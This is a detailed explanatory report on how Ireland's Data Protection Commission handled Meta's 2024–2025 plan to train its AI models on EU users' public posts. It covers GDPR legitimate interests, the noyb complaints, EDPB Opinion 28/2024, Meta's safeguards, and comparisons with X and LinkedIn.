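# The Irish Data Protection Commission and Meta's training of AI on EU users' data

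## Meta's plan and the European rules it had to meet

On 27 May 2025 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, began training its artificial intelligence (AI) models on the public posts of adults in the European Union. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the regulator that supervises Meta's use of personal data across the EU, let the training go ahead after a pause of almost a year and further safeguards. In its annual report of June 2026, the DPC wrote that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant.

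The law at issue is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, in force since May 2018. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU states make up the European Economic Area (EEA).

### What Meta wanted to do

A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text to predict the most plausible next word in a sentence, as ABC News explained in *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta's models, called Llama, powered an assistant named Meta AI. By June 2024 it was running inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the United States and 13 other countries, none of them in Europe.

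Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train AI on public content from the EU/EEA, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Stefano Fratta, a director in Meta's privacy policy team, gave the company's reason in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024). He argued that models trained without European posts would misread regional languages, cultures and topics, and said that Google and OpenAI had already used Europeans' data. A year later, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (Meta, 2025) gave more specific examples, including dialects, hyper-local knowledge and the ways different countries use sarcasm.

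Meta's documents differ on how much data the plan covered. The broadest was the privacy policy due to take effect on 26 June 2024, in which Meta claimed an interest in using people's information to develop "artificial intelligence technology" for its own products and for third parties. A companion page listed the sources: information publicly available online, licensed from other companies, or shared on Meta's services. Meta explicitly excluded only private messages with friends and family, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe*, a summary on a legal blog. The Vienna privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, read the wording as broadly as possible. Its *Complaint* (2024) included closed groups, chats with businesses and the contents of long-dormant accounts as possible training data.

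Meta had described a narrower plan to the DPC. According to an Irish press report that noyb quoted, the company committed to using only what EU adults had shared with a public audience, and "posts not comments". On 10 June 2024, four days after noyb filed its complaint, Fratta confirmed that Meta would use only adults' public content, but he included comments. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would keep these limits and also use people's conversations with Meta AI. It had no such conversations to collect in the EU in 2024 because it did not launch the assistant there until March 2025.

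| Data | Privacy policy due 26 June 2024, with its companion page | Post by Fratta, 10 June 2024 | Announcement by Meta, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and comments | Included | Included, adults only | Included, adults only |
| Non-public posts | Not ruled out | Outside the stated plan | Outside the stated plan |
| Private messages with friends and family | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
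| Accounts of under-18s | No exclusion stated | Excluded | Excluded |
| Conversations with Meta's AI | Not ruled out | Expected "in the future" | Included |
| Licensed data and data from the wider web | Included | No detail | Not mentioned |

Although the 2025 announcement did not mention third-party data (last row), Meta's privacy policy of 27 May 2025 still referred to information from third parties, as the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch noted in *AI hot mess*. Meta later told a German court that it did not train Llama on data from its partners. Pesch also found a gap in the exclusion of private messages. By September 2025, Meta was telling users that it excluded these messages unless someone in the chat chose to share them with its AI.

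Meta also set no limit on how old the content could be. "Public content" meant everything an adult had left visible to everyone, including videos and "all data from the past", as the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

### Why an Irish regulator decides

Under the GDPR, a company that uses personal data in several member states deals mainly with one lead supervisory authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Meta runs its European services through Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, in Dublin, so its lead authority is the DPC, whose orders can bind Meta throughout the EU/EEA. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) pointed out in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) that the DPC could suspend or prohibit the training for as long as Meta failed to demonstrate compliance.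 The DPC can also fine companies that breach the GDPR's basic principles up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

Anyone may complain to the national regulator where they live or work, which must report back to them on progress and outcome. The lead authority must cooperate with the other regulators concerned and try to reach a consensus with them. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national regulators sit, can overrule the lead authority. According to noyb (2024), the EDPB overruled the DPC in an earlier case over Meta, and fines of €395 million followed.

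This process takes time, and noyb said its cases at the DPC were on average more than 16 months old. Article 66 of the GDPR, *Urgency procedure*, offers a faster route. In exceptional circumstances, a regulator that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may skip the usual coordination and order provisional measures immediately. The order applies only in that regulator's territory and for at most three months. Within that time, the regulator can ask the EDPB for an urgent decision, which may extend a national halt across Europe. The EDPB had already issued two urgent binding decisions in matters involving Meta, in 2021 and 2023.

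Norwegian or German regulators could therefore have legally halted Meta's plan in 2024 even if the DPC did nothing. The Norwegian regulator said it had the tools to stop Meta if it found the practice illegal, according to Forbrukerrådet's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training*. But regulators don't have to use this power. When noyb asked for the urgency procedure, the Austrian regulator refused and then forwarded the complaint to the DPC, according to noyb's case file *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

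### The legitimate interests test and a post from 2012

The GDPR allows the use of personal data only on one of six legal bases. Meta chose legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), which allows data use without consent if the use is necessary for a lawful interest and people's own interests and rights do not override that interest. Regulators assess this in three steps, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies them to AI models.

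Suppose that in 2012 a woman in Cork posted a joke on Facebook, in local slang, about her brother's driving. She named him and left the post public.

Meta must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real at present, not speculative. The EDPB says that developing a conversational agent to assist users, for example, may qualify. An assistant that understands Cork slang fits that example well. The phrase in Meta's 2024 policy, "artificial intelligence technology", fits it much less well. noyb's best point on this step was that a technology is a means, and a company cannot justify data use by pointing to the means. noyb also argued that profit is not a legitimate interest and that the GDPR's own examples, such as preventing fraud, are mostly defensive. That reading would rule out most commercial uses, and the EDPB's chatbot example suggests that regulators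 do not read the law so narrowly.

The next step is to decide whether training on the post is necessary, meaning that it would serve the interest and that no less intrusive method would do so. The EDPB tells regulators to look closely at whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. A single post makes no measurable difference to a model, so necessity has to be judged for all the old posts together. Meta argued that without local content it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". noyb replied that other developers had built AI systems with far less data, and that Meta had proposed neither an age limit nor any removal of names. Meta could, for instance, have used only recent posts, or only those of volunteers. In a case about Facebook's data use (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the EU asked whether less restrictive means would work "just as effectively". Nobody outside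 Meta could measure that, and Pesch doubted that even Meta knew whether social media data would substantially improve Llama.

The remaining step is to balance Meta's interest against those of the people in the data, and most of the dispute is about this balance. It depends largely on what a person could reasonably expect. The factors the EDPB lists include whether the data was public, the relationship between the person and the company, the privacy settings of the service, the possible later uses of the model, and whether people know that their data is online. Several of these favour Meta, since the woman chose a public setting, she is Meta's own customer, and Meta notified its users before training began. Other factors count against Meta. Nobody who posted a joke ten years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 had a language model in mind. If the woman has since abandoned her account,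 she may never have seen the notice, and Meta did not notify her brother, who may have no account.

The date of the expectation also matters. A recital in the GDPR's preamble, which noyb cited, refers to what people can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data, which for this post means 2012. But the EDPB includes the information a company gives people among the relevant factors, so a notice from 2025 can count to some extent. noyb relied on the Court's ruling in C-252/21 that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent. It argued that if users did not expect advertising, which everyone knew to be Facebook's business, they could hardly have expected AI training. The comparison is strong on expectations but weaker on intrusion, because personalised advertising profiles an individual, while Meta said it was looking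 for patterns of language.

A company can also shift the balance in its favour with protective measures, such as those Meta added in 2025, but the EDPB warns against counting measures that the GDPR already requires.

### Objection instead of consent

The choice of legal basis determines what happens to the data of people who do nothing. Meta could not have used the Cork post under consent (opt-in) until its author agreed, whereas legitimate interests (opt-out) allowed Meta to use it unless she objected under Article 21 of the GDPR. noyb called consent the logical choice and complained that Meta was making some 400 million people object instead of asking for their consent. Fratta defended legitimate interests as the most appropriate balance at the scale training requires. According to the EDPB, the GDPR does not rank one legal basis above another.

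The opt-out was in one respect more generous than it had to be. Article 21 allows a company to ask for grounds relating to the person's particular situation, whereas the Hamburg authority told users in 2025 that Meta required no reasons. (In 2024 the form had demanded them, yet when noyb entered "no reasons given" Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds.)

Users had to object separately for each account unless they had linked their accounts. Meta applied objections to what a person had published and not to what others had published about them, so an objection by the brother would not have covered his sister's post. Consent from the sister alone would not have solved that problem either. Sources differ on whether users could object to the use of their conversations with Meta AI. HmbBfDI wrote in May 2025 that they could not, while Pesch found in September that Meta's objection page did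 cover these conversations. Meta may have changed the page in between.

### Health, religion and politics

Suppose the joke also mentioned that the brother was driving to chemotherapy. Information about health is special category data, as is information about religion, ethnicity or political opinion. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits its use unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. Even if Meta passed the three-step test, it would also need one of these exceptions, such as explicit consent or the exception for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public".

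The Court read the second of these strictly in C-252/21, so it covers fewer public posts than it might seem to. The Court held that people make such data public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand to open it to an unlimited number of people, for example through settings they fully understood. Even if the sister made that choice for facts about herself, she could not make it for her brother's illness.

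Meta could try to filter such posts out before training, but according to noyb, the company had said in the past that it could not distinguish special category data from other data. Among the public posts of hundreds of millions of people, some lines like the one about chemotherapy are bound to get through.

### Why training is hard to undo

When a user deletes a post, a social network can find the stored record and erase it. A language model has no such record, because training on a text slightly changes some of the billions of numbers that make up the model, and countless other texts change the same numbers. Nobody can currently identify the changes that came from one post and reliably reverse them. The sure way to remove the post's effect is to train a new model from the beginning without it.

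Fratta stressed that a model is not a database of each person's information and that Meta designed it to learn patterns, not to identify anyone. This accurately describes how models work, but a model can still retain personal information. Pesch cited studies in which researchers extracted training data from language models, including two versions of Llama. The data recovered from such models included personal contact details. A filter can keep a phone number out of the model's answers, but the number may still be in the model.

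For this reason the start date was unusually important. noyb based its case for urgency on it, arguing that a three-month halt would only delay Meta, while a wrongful start would be permanent. In June 2024 Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, advised worried users to object before training began. The timing of an objection mattered in the same way in 2025. If the woman in Cork objected on 26 May, Meta had to keep her post out of the training altogether. If she waited until June, Meta had to leave it out of future training, but any model already trained on the post would keep what it had learned.

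## The 2024 complaints, the pause and the European opinion

### Notices, faults and complaints

When Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it would rely on legitimate interests, the DPC raised several concerns, and Meta changed its plan before announcing it. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2024*, under the revised plan Meta would notify users directly, publish more information about its generative AI, offer a practical way to object, and wait at least four weeks after the notice before starting training. In June, it was still unresolved whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

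Meta began sending the notices on 22 May and, by Fratta's count, had sent more than two billion by 10 June. The DPC began receiving reports of faults almost immediately. Users in some countries could not open the objection form, and others could not object in the mobile app. Some who completed the form got an error message or never learned what happened to their objection.

About a week before noyb filed its complaints, the DPC told Euronews that Meta had delayed the launch after enquiries "which have been addressed", Kroet reports in *Meta faces complaints in 11 countries over data use for AI*. Norway's regulator, however, published a blog post on 4 June arguing that the plan's legality was "doubtful", as noyb reported.

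Two days later noyb complained to the regulators of Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain, each time on behalf of local users. Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian Consumer Council, joined the Norwegian complaint. With less than three weeks before the new privacy policy took effect, noyb asked for the urgency procedure.

### noyb's arguments and Meta's replies

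noyb leaned most heavily on C-252/21, a judgment of July 2023 in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Since Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising, the Court of Justice held that their interests overrode Meta's. noyb called the ruling "crystal clear" and took it to mean that Meta had no legitimate interest even in advertising, let alone in AI training. That overstates it. Meta lost because users' interests weighed more, and the Court did not hold that advertising could never be a legitimate interest.

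Another passage of the judgment, which the EDPB quoted in December 2024, is closer to AI training. The Court accepted that "product improvement" could in principle be a legitimate interest, but found it "doubtful" that this interest could override those of users, given the scale of the data use, its impact and the fact that users could not expect it. Training an assistant on users' posts closely resembles product improvement, so this passage helps noyb more than the one on advertising does. But it does not prohibit the practice, and the case partly concerned data Meta had collected about people's visits to other websites and apps, whereas Meta now said it would train on what adults had published on its own services.

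Fratta's reply of 10 June did not discuss the judgment. He wrote that "some activists" were advocating extreme positions that did not reflect European law, and he described a much narrower plan than the one noyb had attacked. If his account was right, noyb's argument that most of the data was private no longer applied. noyb did not accept his account, and on 12 June, according to its case file, it sent the Italian regulator a letter about what it called Meta's "misleading statements to the public".

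The objection that "artificial intelligence technology" is not a purpose was stronger. noyb compared it to giving "airplane" as the aim of a trip to Paris, and pointed out that the phrase would cover a chatbot, credit ranking or a military drone. Fratta's blog post did name a use, the language models behind Meta's AI features, but a blog post is easier to change than a privacy policy. Max Schrems noted on 14 June, in Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024), that Meta had not amended the policy to make its commitment legally binding. Meta also intended to release its model openly, which would let other companies use it for purposes Meta had not chosen. The EDPB later told regulators to expect some detail about the type of model, its functions and any plan to distribute it. Fratta's post came fairly close to that standard, but the policy did not.

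noyb and Meta described the objection form as if it were two different forms. Fratta wrote that users could reach it in three clicks and that it had fewer fields than those of other AI companies. noyb followed the link in Meta's email and had to log in, landed on the newsfeed instead of the form, and had to go back to the email and click again. The form then asked for a country and an email address, both of which Meta already had, and for reasons, which Meta evidently did not examine. A separate form covered data from outside Meta's services, but it required a screenshot of an AI answer containing the person's data, so nobody could use it before training.

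Both descriptions may be accurate, since someone already logged in to the app would have had a shorter route. The faults reported to the DPC support noyb's claim that objecting was harder than it should have been, but not its claim that Meta had designed the form to deter people. Fratta gave the number of notices but not of objections.

He also argued that Meta was more transparent than many of its rivals. This may be true, but a competitor's conduct does not make Meta's lawful. He had cited Google as a precedent, but within months the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the training of one of Google's AI models.

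The law largely supported noyb on special category data. In C-252/21 the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Read literally, that could rule out almost any large collection of social media posts. To show that Meta could not separate sensitive from ordinary data, noyb cited Austria's Supreme Court, which had written in another case that Meta's data processing did not distinguish between them. But that evidence came from earlier disputes and does not prove that Meta would have been unable to filter a training set in 2024. Because Meta limited itself to public content, it also had a better claim to the exception for data that people have manifestly made public, at least where they wrote about themselves. Fratta's post did not address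 the problem.

noyb's accusation of a "deal" between Meta and the DPC had the least behind it. The evidence was a press statement listing the changes Meta had made after the DPC's enquiries. noyb attributed the statement to Meta, while Kroet attributed its opening words to the DPC. Kroet is probably right, because the text refers to Meta in the third person ("Meta has advised the DPC"). Either way, it shows that the two had talked and that Meta had made changes, not that the DPC had promised anything in return. Des Hogan, chairperson of the Data Protection Commission, later wrote in its annual report for 2024 that such engagement does not give companies "advance approval" of their plans. Still, "have been addressed" sounded very much like clearance, and the DPC would now have to judge complaints about a launch it had helped to shape.

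### Who stopped the training

Meta met the DPC on 13 June, according to HmbBfDI, and announced the pause the next day. Meta wrote that it was "disappointed by the request" from the DPC, which it said had acted on behalf of the European regulators. It also said that it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the moment, and that the delay would let it deal with requests from the UK regulator. The DPC's three-sentence statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause" but did not mention a request. The DPC's annual report for 2024 matched Meta's account, saying that the DPC had "requested" a pause and that Meta "agreed to voluntarily pause". Meta had not used data from EU/EEA users in the training before the pause.

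The pause was voluntary in that the DPC had not ordered it. A dispute with X, formerly Twitter, that summer made it clearer what the DPC might have done if Meta had refused. In July the DPC learned that X had started training its Grok model on users' data without planned safeguards, and asked it to stop. When X declined, the DPC applied to the Irish High Court on 8 August to halt the training, using a power it had never used before. X gave in during the proceedings and later deleted the datasets.

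It is less clear why the DPC made its request to Meta. The DPC said that the faults in the notices and the form led to intensive talks, and that it wanted to give the European regulators time to assess whether legitimate interests was the right legal basis. The campaigners attributed the request to pressure. Inger Lise Blyverket, the director of Forbrukerrådet, said that the pause would not have happened without massive pressure, including the complaints, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta utsetter omstridt KI-praksis i Europa*. noyb described a "U-turn" by the DPC after complaints came in and other regulators pushed back.

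The pause came eight days after the complaints, which fits the campaigners' account. The complaints could plausibly have had an effect, since they asked ten regulators outside Ireland for an immediate ban, and the DPC held several "rapid response meetings" with its European counterparts in this period. But the DPC did not mention the complaints when it explained the pause, and both the faults and the Norwegian regulator's doubts came before them. None of these accounts shows what the other regulators told the DPC, or what the DPC told Meta on 13 June. The complaints may have been decisive or may have added to pressure that was already building.

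### What became of the complaints

With the training paused, there was little for an urgent order to stop, and national regulators began sending the complaints to the DPC. The Italian regulator forwarded its complaint on 31 July 2024, and the Austrian regulator did so on 30 August, three weeks after rejecting the urgency request. The Norwegian complaint had followed by 2 September, according to noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

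The only final decision on record concerns the Irish complaint. noyb responded to a preliminary draft of the decision on 30 April 2025, four weeks before Meta began training. The DPC issued the final decision on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists the case as "Lost".

That result does not establish that the training was lawful. noyb had challenged the plan and the privacy policy of June 2024, and Meta carried out a different version a year later, so the DPC could have rejected the complaint without ruling on what Meta did. The DPC's position in June 2026, three months after the decision, was that it had not found the training compliant, which supports this reading.

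At least three other complaints were still open after the training began. In the Norwegian case, noyb received a preliminary draft decision on 20 May 2025 and replied on 28 May, the day after the training began. In the Spanish case, noyb was still sending submissions for the DPC in August 2025. noyb's *C081-03 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* lists another complaint as pending more than 18 months after filing and records no step since. How the remaining complaints ended is unclear.

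### Opinion 28/2024

The pause gave regulators time, but they had no common view of the law to apply. In early 2024 they had not settled even whether personal data used to train a model was still personal data once inside it, as the Data Protection Commission wrote. On 4 September the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which any national regulator can do on a matter of general application. The DPC had never done so before. It asked:

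- whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and how a company can show that it is;
- how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests to develop a model;
- how it can justify relying on them once the model is in use;
- what happens to a finished model if the company trained it unlawfully.

The EDPB adopted its answers on 17 December. They apply to AI models in general, and it did not rule on Meta's plan.

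Anonymity matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If Meta's model were anonymous, the woman in Cork could still object to the use of her 2012 post in training, but she would have no claim over the finished model. The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract a person's data from it directly or obtain it through a query, even by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. For the Cork post, that includes a researcher examining the model's parameters and a neighbour typing in the brother's name.

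The company must supply the evidence. Regulators can examine how it chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's data. They can also examine how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Passing such a test is evidence that the model resists only the attack tested.

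This standard is hard to meet for a company that releases its models openly. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one only employees can use, and a filter on a chatbot's answers offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the model. Fratta's assurance that a model is "not a database" does not meet the standard, because the standard depends on what people can get out of the model.

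The EDPB neither ruled out legitimate interests as a basis for AI training nor gave it general approval. It added a strict condition to the necessity step, under which using personal data is not necessary if a model that uses none would also serve the purpose. It also said that meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements or mentioning a use in a privacy policy is not enough to make people expect that use of their data. Meta's two billion notices therefore counted in its favour but were not enough to show that users expected the training. Meta had an advantage over companies that scrape the web because it had a direct relationship with its users and could easily reach them.

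If people's interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can try to restore the balance with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. The EDPB's examples include:

- a reasonable period between collecting the data and using it;
- an unconditional opt-out before training starts;
- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones;
- deleting data on request even where the GDPR does not require it;
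- a way for people to report that a model has reproduced their data.

Meta's June 2024 plan appears to have included few of the measures on this list. It gave users at least four weeks to object, but they had to give reasons on the form, and noyb found nothing in Meta's documents about removing or disguising names. Replacing real names with fake ones would have especially helped people like the brother in Cork, who could not object to the use of his sister's post. The EDPB considered this measure particularly suitable for language models, where the real names often matter little.

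### Models built unlawfully

If a company has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The regulator also considers a measure's feasibility and cost, and whether the company can repair the damage, for instance by retraining the model.

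How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. If the same company runs a model that still contains personal data, the regulator decides case by case how far the breach affects that use. If the use also relies on legitimate interests, the breach counts in the balancing test. If another company runs the model, that company should have checked that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, and it cannot ignore a finding by a regulator or court. This would matter to businesses that build on an open model such as Llama.

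If the developer trained the model unlawfully but has since made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. A company could therefore break the law in training and keep a usable product. The regulator could still punish the training, and national law may be stricter. The EDPB pointed, for example, to an Italian rule that prohibits the use of unlawfully processed data.

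### What it left to national regulators

The outcome, which the DPC described as a harmonised European position, harmonised regulators' methods more than their conclusions. They now had a shared list of things to check, but each still had to decide whether a particular model was anonymous, whether a company's interest prevailed, whether its safeguards were sufficient and what to do about a breach, so two regulators could disagree about the same model.

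The EDPB also restated the Court's strict reading of the rules on special category data but did not analyse how they apply to AI training, so it did not answer noyb's argument on this point. It did not examine when a company may reuse data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, either. noyb had argued that people shared their posts to take part in a social network, and that AI training was incompatible with that purpose.

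In December 2024 the Data Protection Commission wrote to several of the companies it supervises to draw their attention to the opinion. It reminded them that they also had to deal with special category data and the change of purpose, which the opinion had not covered. It offered to meet them in early 2025 to discuss their assessments and plans before any launch.

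## The regulator's May 2025 statement and its supervision since

Meta sent the Data Protection Commission (DPC) revised documents for its training plan in February 2025, according to the regulator's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026. The DPC reviewed them, took comments from the other European regulators and made recommendations. On 21 May 2025, six days before the training began, it published a list of the changes Meta had made. The DPC described each safeguard in a line or two and gave no figures on how well any of them worked.

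### Notices and objections

Meta notified all users in 2024 and again, with updated wording, in 2025. The notices explained how training would affect people's data and how they could object. They addressed the weakest point in Meta's case, users' expectations. The DPC did not say how many people had seen a notice, or what Meta had done about accounts that nobody had opened for years. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the DPC later warned companies in general against relying on notices that are hard to find or that belong to features people don't use. It added that explaining a data use after it has begun does not make up for failing to explain it before.

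The objection form had caused most of the faults in 2024. The DPC now said the form was easier to use and had been improved to work inside the apps and in every European country. The DPC also said it was still monitoring the rollout, but it did not say how many people had objected or how many objections Meta had turned down. The number of objections would be hard to interpret alone, since a low figure could mean that few people minded or that few noticed. Together with the number of people who had opened the notice, it would be some evidence of what users expected and wanted.

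Users also had more time than under the 2024 plan, which had promised at least four weeks. According to Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025), Meta announced the start date in mid-April, about six weeks ahead. The DPC did not say when the last users received their individual notices, so some may have had less time. The form had been available for over a year, which also counted in Meta's favour, but the plan was on hold for most of that time and users had little reason to look for the form.

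Meta also told people about a control that switches all their published posts from public to private, which excludes them from the planned training. This suits people who have forgotten what they posted ten years ago. It is little use to musicians or shopkeepers who need a public page, because it also hides their posts from the public, so they had to rely on the form.

### De-identification, filters and risk assessments

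The DPC's list covers the technical safeguards in a single line, as "de-identification, filtering of data sets and output filters". De-identification removes or disguises details that could identify a person, for instance by replacing the brother's name in the Cork post with an invented one. A dataset filter drops whole items before training, and could have removed the post because it mentioned chemotherapy. An output filter is applied to the trained model and blocks certain answers, such as a private phone number.

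The protection these measures give depends on how often they fail, and the DPC published nothing about that. In a hypothetical case where ten million public posts mention somebody's health, a filter that catches 99% of them would still let 100,000 into the training data. The error rate also matters legally, because the Court of Justice held in C-252/21 that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the stricter rules. The DPC also did not say which details Meta removes, whether it treats faces in photos as it treats names in text, or who tested the filters.

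Meta also revised three internal documents. The legitimate interests assessment is Meta's own written version of the three-step test. The data protection impact assessment describes the risks to people and how Meta will address them. The compatibility assessment covers whether the new use fits the purpose for which Meta first collected the data. This was one of noyb's main objections, and the EDPB had left the question open. The DPC did not publish the assessments with its statement or say whether it found them convincing.

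The GDPR already requires several of the listed measures, including clear notices, a working way to object and an impact assessment for risky uses. Under the EDPB's approach, these should not add weight to Meta's side in the balancing test. There is a stronger case for counting the de-identification, the longer notice period and the acceptance of objections without reasons.

### An objection in May, an objection in June

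If the woman in Cork objects on 20 May 2025, Meta has to leave out everything she has published on that account, going back to her first public posts in 2012.

If she waits until 20 June to object, the training will have been under way for 24 days. Her objection could still work as well as an early one, unless Meta has already started a training run that included her posts. In that case, the model may have learned from 13 years of them. She has no way of finding out, and the DPC gave no dates for the training runs in its statement or in its annual report a year later.

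A friend of the woman has no account but appears in several of the photos, with her name in the captions. The friend receives no notice. The DPC wrote that it was making sure "all concerned persons" could object to the use of "their public posts", but she has no posts to object about or make private. Article 21 still gives her a right to object, but she would first have to learn about the training, and Meta would then have to find her in other people's albums. In practice, her position depends on what the woman does. If the woman objects on 20 May, the photos are kept out, which incidentally protects the friend. Otherwise the friend has to rely on the de-identification, which might replace her name in a caption and might or might not do anything about her face.

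### Not an approval

The day after the statement, the Law Society of Ireland's headline, *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025), focused on the further report that Meta owed. Kroet (2025) wrote in *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog* that Meta had improved but remained under scrutiny. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ used the DPC's own phrase in *Meta AI introduces 'significant measures' to improve data protection*. The Brussels news service Agence Europe went further, describing the DPC as having approved the data use in *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025).

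The DPC's May 2025 statement was easy to mistake for approval. The DPC praised Meta's "significant measures and improvements", called the company responsive and announced no step to stop the training, and it did not say that this fell short of approval. A court in Cologne took the statement into account that same week.

A year later the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said explicitly that it "has not approved or found compliant" the training. It added that the same is true of all its engagements, so the statement is no sign of particular doubts about Meta. The statement leaves open whether the training was legal. Under the GDPR, companies do not normally need a regulator's permission before they use personal data, so training without approval was not irregular. They must be able to show that they comply, and the regulator can step in if they don't.

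### The report Meta owes

The DPC required Meta to evaluate its safeguards and report on whether they were effective and appropriate. In May 2025 it expected this evaluation in October, five months after the start of the training. It later wrote in its annual report that the evaluation was due "once a training run with EU/EEA data has been completed". It did not explain the change. There may be a good technical reason, since nobody can properly test an output filter before the model produces output. But the new deadline depends on Meta's schedule.

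Two similar reports had followed the same five-month interval. LinkedIn had to submit its report within five months of starting to train. The other report covered Meta's use of facial recognition to detect scam advertisements that misuse pictures of celebrities. Meta began using the technology for this purpose in the EU in March 2025, and the DPC received the report in August. The DPC shared it with the other European regulators, but the only part of its contents it made public was Meta's claim that a number of public figures and their teams had responded well. The public may not learn much more from the report on AI training.

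The annual report's wording implies that Meta had not yet delivered the AI report when the DPC wrote the entry. It is unclear whether Meta has delivered it since.

It is also unclear which models were trained on the data. The DPC has referred to Meta's large language model and its "generative AI model(s)" without naming any. Meta's transparency site lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI among its training data, but does not link them to a particular model or region. Meta has released new models since the training began. It put Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. AIAL, a Dublin research group that scores these summaries, classed the model as new rather than an adaptation of an older one in *Muse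 Spark* (2026). Muse Image followed on 7 July, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for that model.

Based on the dates, either model could have been trained on Europeans' posts, but the dates don't prove that either was. If Muse Spark was, Meta must have completed a training run with EU data by April 2026, yet in June the DPC still described the report as due. One explanation is that Muse Spark was not trained on the data. Another is that the DPC was describing the position at the end of 2025, the year its annual report covered.

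### How the DPC treated X and LinkedIn

The DPC has dealt with at least two other social networks that wanted to train AI on what their European users had posted.

| | Meta | LinkedIn | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the DPC learned of the plan | Meta told it in March 2024 | LinkedIn told it in March 2025 | It found out in July 2024, after training had begun |
| Start of training | 27 May 2025 | Planned for early November 2025 | Before July 2024 |
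| What the DPC did | Asked for a pause, then made recommendations | Made recommendations | Went to the High Court in August 2024, opened an inquiry in April 2025 |
| Report on safeguards | Due after a completed training run | Due within five months of the start | – |
| Position in the annual report of June 2026 | Neither approved nor found compliant | Neither approved nor found compliant, but no further intervention necessary "at present" | Inquiry listed among those opened in 2025 |

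The DPC announced three new inquiries in 2025, which are formal investigations that can end in a binding decision and a fine. Only the inquiry into X was about AI training. Opening an inquiry is not a finding against a company, so this does not mean that the DPC considers Meta's use of posts more lawful than X's. The clearest difference on record is that Meta paused when the DPC asked it to, whereas X at first refused.

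LinkedIn is the closer comparison. Like Meta, it presented its plan in advance, relied on an opt-out and made changes that the DPC had recommended. Some of its changes went further than Meta's. LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would use and the period they would come from, improved its measures for excluding users under 18, and added filters for pages and groups where people were likely to share sensitive information, including trade union content. The DPC mentioned no reduction in the amount or age of the data in Meta's case. A five-year limit, for example, would have excluded the Cork joke of 2012 even if its author had not objected. It is unclear whether the DPC asked Meta for such a limit.

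The DPC also wrote that LinkedIn's measures had "sufficiently addressed" its concerns, so it did not consider further intervention necessary at present. By June 2026 it had made no such statement about Meta. The same annual report's entries on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Etsy's customer service chatbot also lack one, so its absence from Meta's entry does not show that the DPC was less satisfied with Meta. The noyb complaints would also have given the DPC a reason not to declare its concerns about Meta settled, although it did not give that reason.

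### The case for supervision before launch

In September 2026, the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a defence of this way of working. It describes supervision as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies voluntarily show the regulator unreleased products and the regulator tries to influence their design. The DPC keeps this work separate from complaints and formal inquiries.

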